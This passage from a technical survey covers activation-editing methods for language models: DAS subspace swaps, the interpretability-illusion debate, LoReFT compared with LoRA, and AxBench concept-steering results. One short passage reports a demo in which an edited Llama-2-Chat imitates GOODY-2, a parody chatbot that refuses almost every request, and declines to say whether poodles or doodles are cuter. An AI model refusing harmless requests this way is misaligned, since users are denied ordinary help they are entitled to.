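The learned edit's failure on new problems seems simpler to explain by training never finding a subspace that controls the carry than by overfitting. Accuracy was just as poor on a separate set of 256 pairs used to choose between training runs, at 3.1% and 9.4%. If the edit had worked during development and then failed to generalize, accuracy would have been higher on that set than on the new problems. There is no accuracy figure for the 1,024 training pairs, so some memorisation remains possible.

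Too low a rank can't be the reason either, because the swap included half the hidden state. If anything, the swap was too broad, since in the early version it left the other digits intact only 62.5% of the time.

Two further tests suggest that the failure comes from where the edit acts or how the model handles carries. The first swapped the complete hidden states of eight tokens at layer 27 between problems, without using a learned subspace, and never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs. The second used linear classifiers that could detect an incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Clamping the hidden state along a classifier's direction had no more effect on the answer than equally large pushes in random directions. The model may spread the carry over many tokens, encode it nonlinearly, or not add column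 by column at all. These tests can't distinguish between those possibilities.

### Dormant pathways

A swap that succeeds raises a different worry, which is that it may work by a route that the unedited model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its own input. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is

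y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the base's state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This equals the source's output, although the third unit hasn't changed. The disconnected and dormant units produced the effect together, as two such components may have done in CausalGym.

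Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". The feature to swap was the order in which the first clause mentions the two names. They trained one rank-one DAS edit on the residual stream in layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP, just before its last matrix. That matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output.

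The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappears and how often its answer flips. A loss of more than 100% means that the average preference has reversed.

| Place | What they swapped | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP | all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
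| Residual stream | learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part removes most of the effect, and swapping everything slightly strengthens the original preference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The problem also appeared in subspaces with 100 dimensions.

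The residual-stream direction does much better. Every direction there affects some later layer, so "disconnected" in those rows means having no effect on the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the residual stream, so the feature can't bypass the edit at that token. Steering usually edits the residual stream too, so this objection applies less to it. Editing the learned direction also flipped more answers than editing the whole state. The same pattern looked suspicious in CausalGym, but here the direction passes the other checks.

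Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same numbers, with 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they regard the 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that a loss of preference can look large when little has happened. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, about half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues reply in their own paper that several parts of a network often share a signal, so a part that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

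Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so a direction could pass by making the model always give the source's answer, whatever the facts were. DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

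In their reply, Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test that removes the disconnected part may reject genuine features. Natural hidden states vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so the direction of a genuine feature will usually have a disconnected part too. They illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which actually carries x. Removing the disconnected part of the unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

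But this result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. The swap then moves the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore shrinks the gap, contrary to the reply's claim that it would widen it. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. We therefore can't use the toy network to determine whether the test is sound. The general point about natural variation still holds and is a reason not to rely on this test alone.

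The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who led the original work on DAS and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the critique (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the same title.

### Hidden states outside the natural range

Activating a dormant direction gives the model a hidden state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that edits often have this effect, even when every value they insert also occurs on ordinary inputs. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

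Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited hidden states for mean-difference edits, Boundless DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features. In all three cases, including mean-difference edits, which aren't trained, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Their worked example of a harmful case uses a mean-difference vector. States of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One unit in the next layer outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four natural states. Adding the vector to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network classifies this state as A only because of this unit, while the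 two units that normally indicate class A stay at 0.

A mean difference is still less likely than DAS to exploit a dormant direction, but the example shows that it can, because adding the average difference to an individual state can produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

The unnatural part of an edited state does no harm if it doesn't affect the later layers. If it activates a unit that is normally silent, the edit may give the expected answer in the test and a different one elsewhere. In an extension of the same example, the edited state leads to class A in one context and to a third class, C, in another. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states are from natural ones.

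They also propose a way to reduce the distance during training. They average natural states that already have the feature values the edit should produce, and penalise the edited state's distance from that average. The DAS loss still trains the edit to produce the right output, so this combines training with averaging. On the price task from Boundless DAS, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

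In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. These subspaces also worked better on classes that were absent from training. Across 30 runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes, and larger distances were associated with lower accuracy. This result is promising for edits that have to generalize, but it comes only from small artificial networks. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence, and a state close to the natural ones can still activate a unit that should be inactive.

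## Low-rank representation finetuning as a substitute for weight finetuning

DAS can't be used for finetuning as it stands, because each edit needs a second text to supply the new coordinates. LoReFT computes these coordinates from the hidden state, using parameters trained on ordinary prompts and answers. In 2024 it did better than LoRA on commonsense questions and instruction following but worse on arithmetic. LoRA has done better in most later tests on newer models. LoReFT's formula can express any steering vector, so when a steering vector outperforms it, the cause must be the training or the choice of layers and tokens.

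### From a swap to a trained edit

A researcher who tests a hypothesis with the DAS swap, h → h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh), can pick a suitable source text. Someone who wants a model to answer science questions better has no such text to copy from. *ReFT* therefore replaces the source's coordinates, Rs, with a learned function of the current state:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R still span the edited subspace, and W and b set the new coordinates. Multiplying out the bracket gives

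h → h + Rᵀb + Rᵀ(W − R)h

The term Rᵀb is a steering vector, the same for every token. The last term depends on h and lies in the span of the same r directions. A LoReFT edit is therefore a steering vector plus a correction that varies with the input.

Training minimises the usual loss, the negative log-probability of the target answer. As with LoRA, each example needs only a prompt and an answer, with no source text.

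*ReFT* also introduces a simpler variant, DiReFT:

h → h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

DiReFT drops LoReFT's subtraction of Rh and its requirement that the directions be orthonormal, which makes training faster. The two formulas can still express exactly the same edits. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns any LoReFT edit into a DiReFT edit. Conversely, the rows of W₂ span at most r dimensions, so any DiReFT edit can be rewritten in LoReFT's form using r orthonormal directions whose span contains those rows. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from training.

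### Why an edit can stand in for new weights

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) works out when editing hidden states can have the same effect as finetuning. In simplified form, an MLP computes Bφ(Ah), where A and B are weight matrices and φ is a nonlinear function. If finetuning changes A by a small amount ΔA, the input to φ changes by (ΔA)h. Editing h by δ changes that input by Aδ. When δ is a linear function of h, as it is in LoReFT apart from a constant term, both changes are linear in h. A fixed δ produces the same change for every token.

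Finetuning can also change B, which adds (ΔB)φ(Ah) to the MLP's output. An edit before the MLP has no corresponding term, so Adila and colleagues recommend editing after the MLP, once the layer has added its output to the residual stream, which is also where LoReFT edits.

Representation finetuning only approximates weight finetuning, and the approximation holds for small changes. An edit to the layer's output acts on the sum of the old state and the MLP's contribution, so it can't always rescale one without the other. Finetuning the MLP changes its contribution but leaves the old state unchanged.

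### Layers, tokens and parameters

LoReFT edits the representations of the first p and last s prompt tokens at every chosen layer. With p = s = 7 and a prompt of 100 tokens, it edits those of tokens 1–7 and 94–100. If the prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, each group shrinks to about half the prompt. The model processes the prompt once and stores the results used by later tokens, so the edit adds no computation while the model generates its answer.

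*ReFT* found that editing several tokens always beat editing one, but that editing too many could slow training. It recommends starting with all layers and a low rank, such as four, because a higher rank did not always help. The edited tokens in a layer can also share one set of parameters, which saves memory and sometimes raises accuracy.

R and W each have r × d entries and b has r, so an edit has 2rd + r parameters per layer. For Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, a rank-four edit has 18,436 parameters, while a steering vector has 2,304. LoRA trains far more parameters than either. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT at rank eight in all 32 layers trains about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031% of the model's size, while the LoRA baseline trains 0.826%, about 27 times as many.

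### Steering vectors as a special case

When W = R, LoReFT adds only the fixed vector Rᵀb, so it can reproduce any mean-difference addition αv at the same layer and tokens. For example, if v = (3, 4) and α = 2, then R = (0.6, 0.8), the unit vector along v, and b = 10 give Rᵀb = (6, 8), which is 2v. At a higher rank, the remaining entries of b can be zero. With W = R and b = 0, LoReFT leaves the model unchanged.

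So if LoReFT scores below the unedited model, or below a steering vector at the same layer and tokens, the cause is its training rather than its formula. Training either failed to find good parameter values or found values that fit the training examples but not the test examples.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) used the official LoReFT code with Qwen2.5-3B on αNLI, a task in which the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The unedited model was right 66.6% of the time. Training failed at LoReFT's published learning rate. The loss got stuck at ln 2, the loss for giving each answer a probability of one half, and accuracy fell to 50.9%. A single rerun with the same formula, layers and tokens, but a third of the learning rate, reached 79.7%.

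The reverse question is how much LoReFT gains from being able to do more than add a vector. *ReFT* answers it with an ablation on four sets of arithmetic problems, using the same layers and tokens throughout:

| Trained edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Clamp, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| LoReFT without subtracting Rh | 42.9 | 49.3 |
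| LoReFT without orthonormal directions | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |

On LLaMA-7B, the fixed vector trails LoReFT by 11.3 points, although both are trained. Replacing the fixed vector with a clamp closes about half of that gap, and most of the corresponding gap on LLaMA-13B. A fixed vector always has rank one, and making the edit depend on the input lets it use more directions, so the gain combines both effects. The gap may also be somewhat too large because the fixed vector ran with settings tuned for LoReFT.

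The last four rows can all express the same edits, yet they differ by up to 2.3 points on LLaMA-7B. A gap of that size between two trained edits can therefore come from the way someone wrote the formula or tuned the training. (Only DiReFT had its own tuning.)

### The 2024 results

For its commonsense experiment, *ReFT* trained each model on about 170,000 multiple-choice questions and tested it on eight datasets. Llama-3 8B averaged 86.6% with LoReFT, 80.8% with LoRA and 85.2% with DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, so the size of LoReFT's lead depends heavily on the baseline. *ReFT* took the baseline scores from earlier papers and trained LoReFT for more passes over the data than the baselines had. To check whether the extra passes mattered, it also trained LoReFT on LLaMA-7B for three passes, the same number as DoRA. LoReFT's average fell from 80.2% to 79.5%, still above DoRA's 78.1%.

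"ReFT: Representation Finetuning for Language Models" tested instruction-following by training Llama-2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of highly rated answers, and having GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The model trained with LoReFT won 85.60% of the comparisons, compared with 81.48% for LoRA and 80.93% for full finetuning. With only 1,000 training examples, LoReFT still won 81.91%.

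On arithmetic with LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. The gap was much larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where LoReFT scored 26.0% and LoRA 37.5%. On AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra questions, LoReFT was ahead by 2.5 points. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the GSM8K result, because LoReFT's settings were chosen on 300 held-out GSM8K training problems. The same settings were then reused for the commonsense questions, where LoReFT did better than LoRA.

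### Why arithmetic is harder

The model answers immediately in the commonsense tests but writes out its reasoning first in the arithmetic tests. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's effect weakens as the answer gets longer, and adds that the arithmetic tasks are harder overall. The weakening is plausible for an edit that changes only the prompt, since each new token attends to more unedited text than the last.

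Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well on instruction-following, where answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long. In another experiment in the same paper, a rank-one edit to a single prompt token at one layer made LLaMA-7B recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake, but the limit for random tokens was 128. The model had probably already memorised the book, so the edit only had to trigger the recitation. Similarly, an edited model may be able to maintain a helpful style by continuing from what it has already written, while a calculation needs new, correct steps throughout.

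Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, propose almost the opposite explanation, that the edit's effect builds up. When they had an edited model begin a solution and the unedited model finish it, final accuracy fell as the edited beginning got longer. They also found that the edits disturbed the direction along which the model represents the size of numbers, and they attribute 18.4% of the edited model's errors to confused or forgotten numbers.

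These explanations are compatible because they concern different edits. Liang and colleagues diagnosed a method that rescales every entry of the hidden state and adds a trained vector, normally at every token, so errors can accumulate. The effect of LoReFT's edit to the prompt is more likely to fade, so their diagnosis doesn't directly explain LoReFT's losses. They also tested LoReFT. On three sets of maths problems, it lowered the average accuracy of all five Llama and Qwen models they tried by 3.6 to 8.1 points. With LoRA, trained on the same data, average accuracy stayed within a point of the original models'.

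LLaMA-7B had a lot of room to improve through finetuning, but these newer models already solved 75–93% of the problems without it. They had little to gain that could offset any damage from the edit, so the damage shows up as lower accuracy. LoReFT can also leave the hidden states unchanged, which would have prevented the drop, so the problem is again the particular edit that training found.

The choice of tokens accounts for some of the gap on arithmetic. In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept LoReFT's formula but, for each input and layer, chose tokens that attend strongly to themselves or receive a lot of attention from others. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B scored 14.6% without finetuning and 29.0% with LoReFT at its usual positions. All twelve versions of their selection rule improved on this modestly, scoring between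 29.6% and 32.8%. LoRA still scored higher, at 36.7% with rank 8 and 38.5% with rank 64.

Huang and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning on commonsense questions. With Llama-3 8B, LoReFT scored 60.2% on SocialIQA and 66.0% on OpenBookQA, compared with 82.0% and 87.5% in the 2024 experiment, which didn't use written reasoning. This fits the idea that LoReFT does best when answers are short. But the new training set was also smaller and had a different mix of questions, and Huang and colleagues didn't run LoRA on it, so we can't tell whether LoRA would have dropped as much.

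### Comparisons on newer models

Adila and colleagues compared LoReFT and LoRA, both at rank eight, on three commonsense benchmarks, two maths benchmarks and a test of long nested lists. They edited all layers and chose the best of five learning rates for each method. They also trained a single fixed vector per layer. The table gives the average difference from full finetuning, in percentage points:

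| Model | LoRA | LoReFT | One trained vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | −2.8 | −1.7 |

LoReFT had an advantage on commonsense questions in 2024, but here LoRA beat it on all three commonsense benchmarks with all four models, sometimes by small margins.

The last column is more surprising, since a fixed vector is a special case of LoReFT and did much worse in the 2024 ablation. The results for Adila and colleagues' main method add to the puzzle. It is DiReFT without the constant b, so LoReFT can express all of its edits, yet it came within 0.7 points of full finetuning on both of the smallest models. LoReFT's orthonormal directions could make training harder, but removing that constraint hardly changed the scores in 2024. It seems likelier that the edits acted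 on different tokens. If the LoReFT baseline edited only its usual prompt tokens while the other edits acted on every token, the fixed vectors would have kept influencing the answer throughout. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully separate the effect of where an edit acts from the effect of its form.

On instruction-following, their results are closer to those from 2024. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. The win rate with LoReFT was 10.96% at rank 16 in all layers and 9.50% at rank four in four layers. With LoRA, it was 10.52% at rank eight and 9.59% at rank 16. The standard errors were 0.4 to 0.5 points, so these scores don't show which method is better.

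Luo and colleagues' αNLI experiment is more favourable to LoReFT, which beat the other hidden-state edits at all three model sizes once they had fixed the learning rate. LoFiT, which adds trained fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, trailed LoReFT by 3.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and only 0.8 at 7 billion. In the 7-billion-parameter model, LoFiT trained about 10,000 parameters and LoReFT 1.6 million. The extra capacity also hurt performance outside the training task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, the same model fell from 86.0% to 64.5% with LoReFT and to 83.4% with LoFiT.

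The results of these experiments probably differ partly because LoReFT needs many settings. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes the uneven results of trained hidden-state edits to hand-chosen settings that suit some tasks better than others. For example, Luo and colleagues' failed run used a learning rate tuned for a different model.

### Demonstrations of concept control

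The *ReFT* paper shows how steering with a mean-difference vector fits into its framework, but it never tests such a vector against LoReFT. It also doesn't measure concept control, which AxBench later measured for both methods. It gives sample answers from two related demonstrations but doesn't score them.

Researchers trained a rank-four edit at a single layer and token to make Llama-2-Chat imitate GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses almost every request on ethical grounds. After less than 30 seconds of training on five examples, the edited model declined to say whether poodles or doodles are cuter.

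In the other demonstration, the team split a rank-eight edit in half, training four directions to complete English sentences in German and the other four to follow instructions. With both halves active, LLaMA-7B answered English instructions in German, although the edit's training data contained no examples of that combination. Adding two steering vectors might have done the same, but the team didn't test this.

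## AxBench: adding a concept to a model's answers

The LoReFT demonstrations of concept control included no scores and no comparison with a steering vector. Wu and colleagues added both in 2025 with AxBench, which tests how well a method gets a model to include a given concept in its answers. A trained direction scored more than twice as high as the difference-of-means vector, although both used the same fixed edit at the same layer. Prompting scored higher still, especially on the larger of the two models.

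### Concepts and training examples

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each hidden state from a few learned directions, or features. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short label for each feature in Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models. Language models generated each label from texts on which the feature was active.

Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Each site has its own 500 concepts because each layer has its own autoencoder. Both models are the instruction-tuned versions, which answer requests instead of just continuing text.

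Each concept comes with 72 positive and 72 negative examples. The positive examples are answers in which GPT-4o-mini followed an instruction and worked in the concept. The negative ones are ordinary answers to other instructions. Generating the data for a new concept costs less than a cent, according to Wu and colleagues. The mean difference and the trained edits all use these examples, but prompting doesn't need them. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini turns the concept's label into a request to include the concept, and this request goes before the user's instruction.

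### How AxBench scores an answer

The steering test uses 10 instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. The steered model answers each instruction in up to 128 tokens at each of 14 steering factors. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best factor, and the other five are used to score the method. Using the same instructions for both would overstate how well the method works, because the best of 14 noisy results is partly luck.

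A second language model then judges each answer on three questions, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each:

- Does the answer contain the concept?
- Is it related to the instruction?
- Is it fluent?

For the second question, the judge's instructions are to consider only whether the answer is on the right topic, so an answer full of mistakes can still get 2 points.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept score C, the instruction score I and the fluency score F:

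overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little below their ordinary average of 1.33. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0.

Suppose the concept is hair and the instruction is to explain how a bank loan works. A clear explanation that never mentions hair gets 0 overall, and so does a fluent paragraph about hair that never mentions loans. A clear explanation with one awkward mention of hair gets 1, 2 and 2, which makes 1.5. An unsteered model will therefore score close to 0 on most concepts, however good its answers are. Very different results can also produce the same average. A method would average 0.5 if a quarter of its answers were perfect and the rest got 0, or if half got 1 for everything and the rest got 0.

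Raising the steering factor usually raises the concept score and lowers the instruction score. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) illustrates the effect on text by steering Gemma-2-2B with a feature for hair, starting from the words "She saw a". At a low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At a high strength, it only repeated "hair". A method does well on AxBench if it can add a lot of the concept before the answer becomes incoherent or goes off topic.

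### ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector

Along with the benchmark, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, short for rank-one representation finetuning. It learns a single direction w that serves both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. At each token i, the detector's output is the hidden state's coordinate along w, with negative values set to zero:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵀhᵢ)

During training, the edit adds w to every token with a strength m that depends on the text:

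hᵢ → hᵢ + m w, where m is the average of the k largest aᵢ

The loss has two parts:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + λ Σ aᵢ, where the second sum leaves out the k largest aᵢ

The first part is the usual loss on the target answer, computed with the edit in place. The second part penalises detector outputs outside the top k, so that w responds to only a few tokens. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

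For example, if a text has four tokens with detector outputs of 0, 1, 5 and 3, and k = 2, the strength is (5 + 3)/2 = 4, so the edit adds 4w to all four hidden states. The penalty is λ(0 + 1) = λ.

Because m comes from the detector, the loss on the answer also trains the detector. On a positive example, a larger m lowers the loss if w makes the concept more likely. On a negative example, the target answer doesn't contain the concept, so pushing towards the concept would raise the loss. Training therefore favours a w along which negative examples have small coordinates.

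After training, the varying strength disappears. To steer, one adds αw with a fixed α, exactly as with a mean-difference vector. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean then have the same rank, layer, tokens and search for the best factor, and neither edit depends on the input. They differ only in how they find the direction. (ReFT-r1 does learn its direction with a strength that varies between texts, so its test conditions don't quite match its training.)

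AxBench also includes a simpler trained vector, the supervised steering vector (SSV). Training adds w itself to the hidden states and minimises only the loss on the answers, without a detector, a penalty or negative examples. Of the methods in AxBench, SSV most directly replaces averaging with training.

### Steering scores

The table gives the overall scores at the four sites:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
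|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

ReFT-r1 scored two to three times as high as the mean difference at every site. The two edits differ only in their direction, so this is good evidence that training produced better directions than averaging, at least from these examples.

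SSV makes the result harder to interpret because it is also a trained direction, yet it did much worse than the mean difference. Either ReFT-r1's detector and penalty are essential, or SSV's training went wrong for reasons that have little to do with the idea behind SSV. A later rerun supports the second explanation.

Prompting isn't applied at a particular layer, so the difference of 0.033 between its scores for layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model must come from the different concepts tested and from chance. LoReFT scores within 0.01 of prompting at both layers, so the two are equally good on that model. ReFT-r1 reached 91% of prompting's score at layer 10 and 70% at layer 20.

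The gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting is much wider on the 9B model, where ReFT-r1 reached 59% of prompting's score at layer 20 and 37% at layer 31. Most of the change comes from prompting, whose average score rose by about 0.36, presumably because the larger model follows requests better. ReFT-r1's average fell slightly, from 0.571 to 0.516, and the difference-of-means vector's stayed at 0.24. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat the gap as a failure of interpretability, but prompting still works better for someone who only wants the concept in the answer.

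Layer depth also matters. ReFT-r1 and the mean difference did worse at the later site in each model, where the mean difference lost 40–50% of its score. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' earlier finding that a single fixed vector does poorly near the output. LoReFT and LoRA hardly changed between sites, which makes sense because neither is confined to the site's layer.

Wu and colleagues also compared each method with sparse-autoencoder steering, concept by concept, and counted a tie as half a win. On average, prompting won 94.5% of these comparisons, LoReFT 89.0%, ReFT-r1 81.8%, the mean difference 58.7% and SSV 40.5%. The last figure shows how little a win rate can mean here. SSV almost never added the concept, but it still tied with the autoencoder on the many concepts where both failed. (The official leaderboard labels its main steering column "win rate", but the numbers in it are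 overall scores on the 0-to-2 scale, which is why some are above 1.)

None of these scores is the limit for a rank-one edit. RePS, a later method, trains the same kind of vector with a different objective and averages 0.720 in the steering results on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench has a second test, in which each method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. For a method with a direction w, the score of a text comes from the largest coordinate along w among its tokens. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the average detection scores from Stanford NLP with the steering scores:

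| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 detect concepts about equally well, but ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as the mean difference and over five times as well as the probe. So a direction can detect a concept well without steering it well. The two rows for autoencoder features support this too, and leave less room for other explanations. Choosing the feature that best separates the examples, instead of the one whose label supplied the concept, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

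The averages include one site where ReFT-r1 did poorly, layer 31 of the 9B model. Its detection score there was 0.869, against 0.921 for the mean difference. It had the highest detection score at the other three sites, between 0.952 and 0.966. ReFT-r1's steering was also at its worst at layer 31, so its training may have worked less well there.

Arad and colleagues used individual autoencoder features to study why detection and steering performance differ. They projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then computed two scores for each feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature increases the model's chance of producing a token from the list.

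A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A hair feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and it could steer the text while keeping the text readable.

Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. So a direction can represent recent input without having much effect on the next output. Mean differences and probes use only the hidden states, so neither method favours directions that affect the output, whereas ReFT-r1 does because it is trained to make the target answers more likely.

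This explanation fits ReFT-r1's lead, but Arad and colleagues tested autoencoder features, not difference-of-means vectors, so applying it here is an inference. It also can't explain why steering in AxBench was worse at the later layers, where Arad and colleagues found most of the output features.

### What LoReFT's lead can and can't tell us

LoReFT has the highest average score of any edit in the original results, 0.198 above ReFT-r1. Both are trained. LoReFT computes its change from the hidden state, within a subspace of several dimensions, and applies it at several layers but only to the prompt, whereas ReFT-r1 adds one fixed vector at one layer to every token in the prompt and the answer.

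Any of these could account for the gap. The extra layers alone would give LoReFT an advantage at the two late sites, where a single vector does poorly. The 128-token limit on answers may also help LoReFT. If an edit to the prompt loses its effect as the answer grows, the limit would hide most of that loss. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues didn't vary the length, but the same ranking may not hold for long texts.

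### Was the mean difference at a disadvantage?

The training examples create a different problem for the comparison between ReFT-r1 and the mean difference. Positive and negative examples answer different instructions, so they can differ in topic and genre as well as in the concept. AxBench assigns each concept to text, code or mathematics, and subtracting an average of other answers from an average of coding answers gives a vector that partly represents code.

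A made-up example shows how large this part could be. Suppose one token in twenty expresses the concept, and each of those tokens is shifted by 10 along the concept's direction. The average shift over all tokens is then 0.5. If every token in a coding answer is shifted by 1 along a direction for code, the average shift along that direction is 1, so the mean difference points more towards code than towards the concept. This affects training less, because the model already has an instruction to write code, and a push towards code therefore does little to lower the loss.

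Wu and colleagues didn't measure this effect, so we can only infer that it influenced their results, though the influence could have been large. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues, skewed topics cut the steering score of a mean-difference vector by nearly half. That is almost as large a factor as the one separating the scores of ReFT-r1 and the mean difference.

The confound may also have inflated the mean difference's detection score. If the test texts differ in topic and genre in the same way as the training texts, a vector that picks up these differences will separate the test texts well even if it doesn't capture the concept.

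Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran a comparison that largely removes the problem. They used AxBench's 500 concepts but had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write new pairs of examples. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept, so the instruction's topic and genre cancel out of the mean difference. The table shows the change in three scores relative to the unsteered model for 50 of the concepts, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Each score runs from 0 to 2.

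| Method | Concept, gain | Instruction, loss | Fluency, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| SSV | 0.706 | 0.541 | 0.348 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
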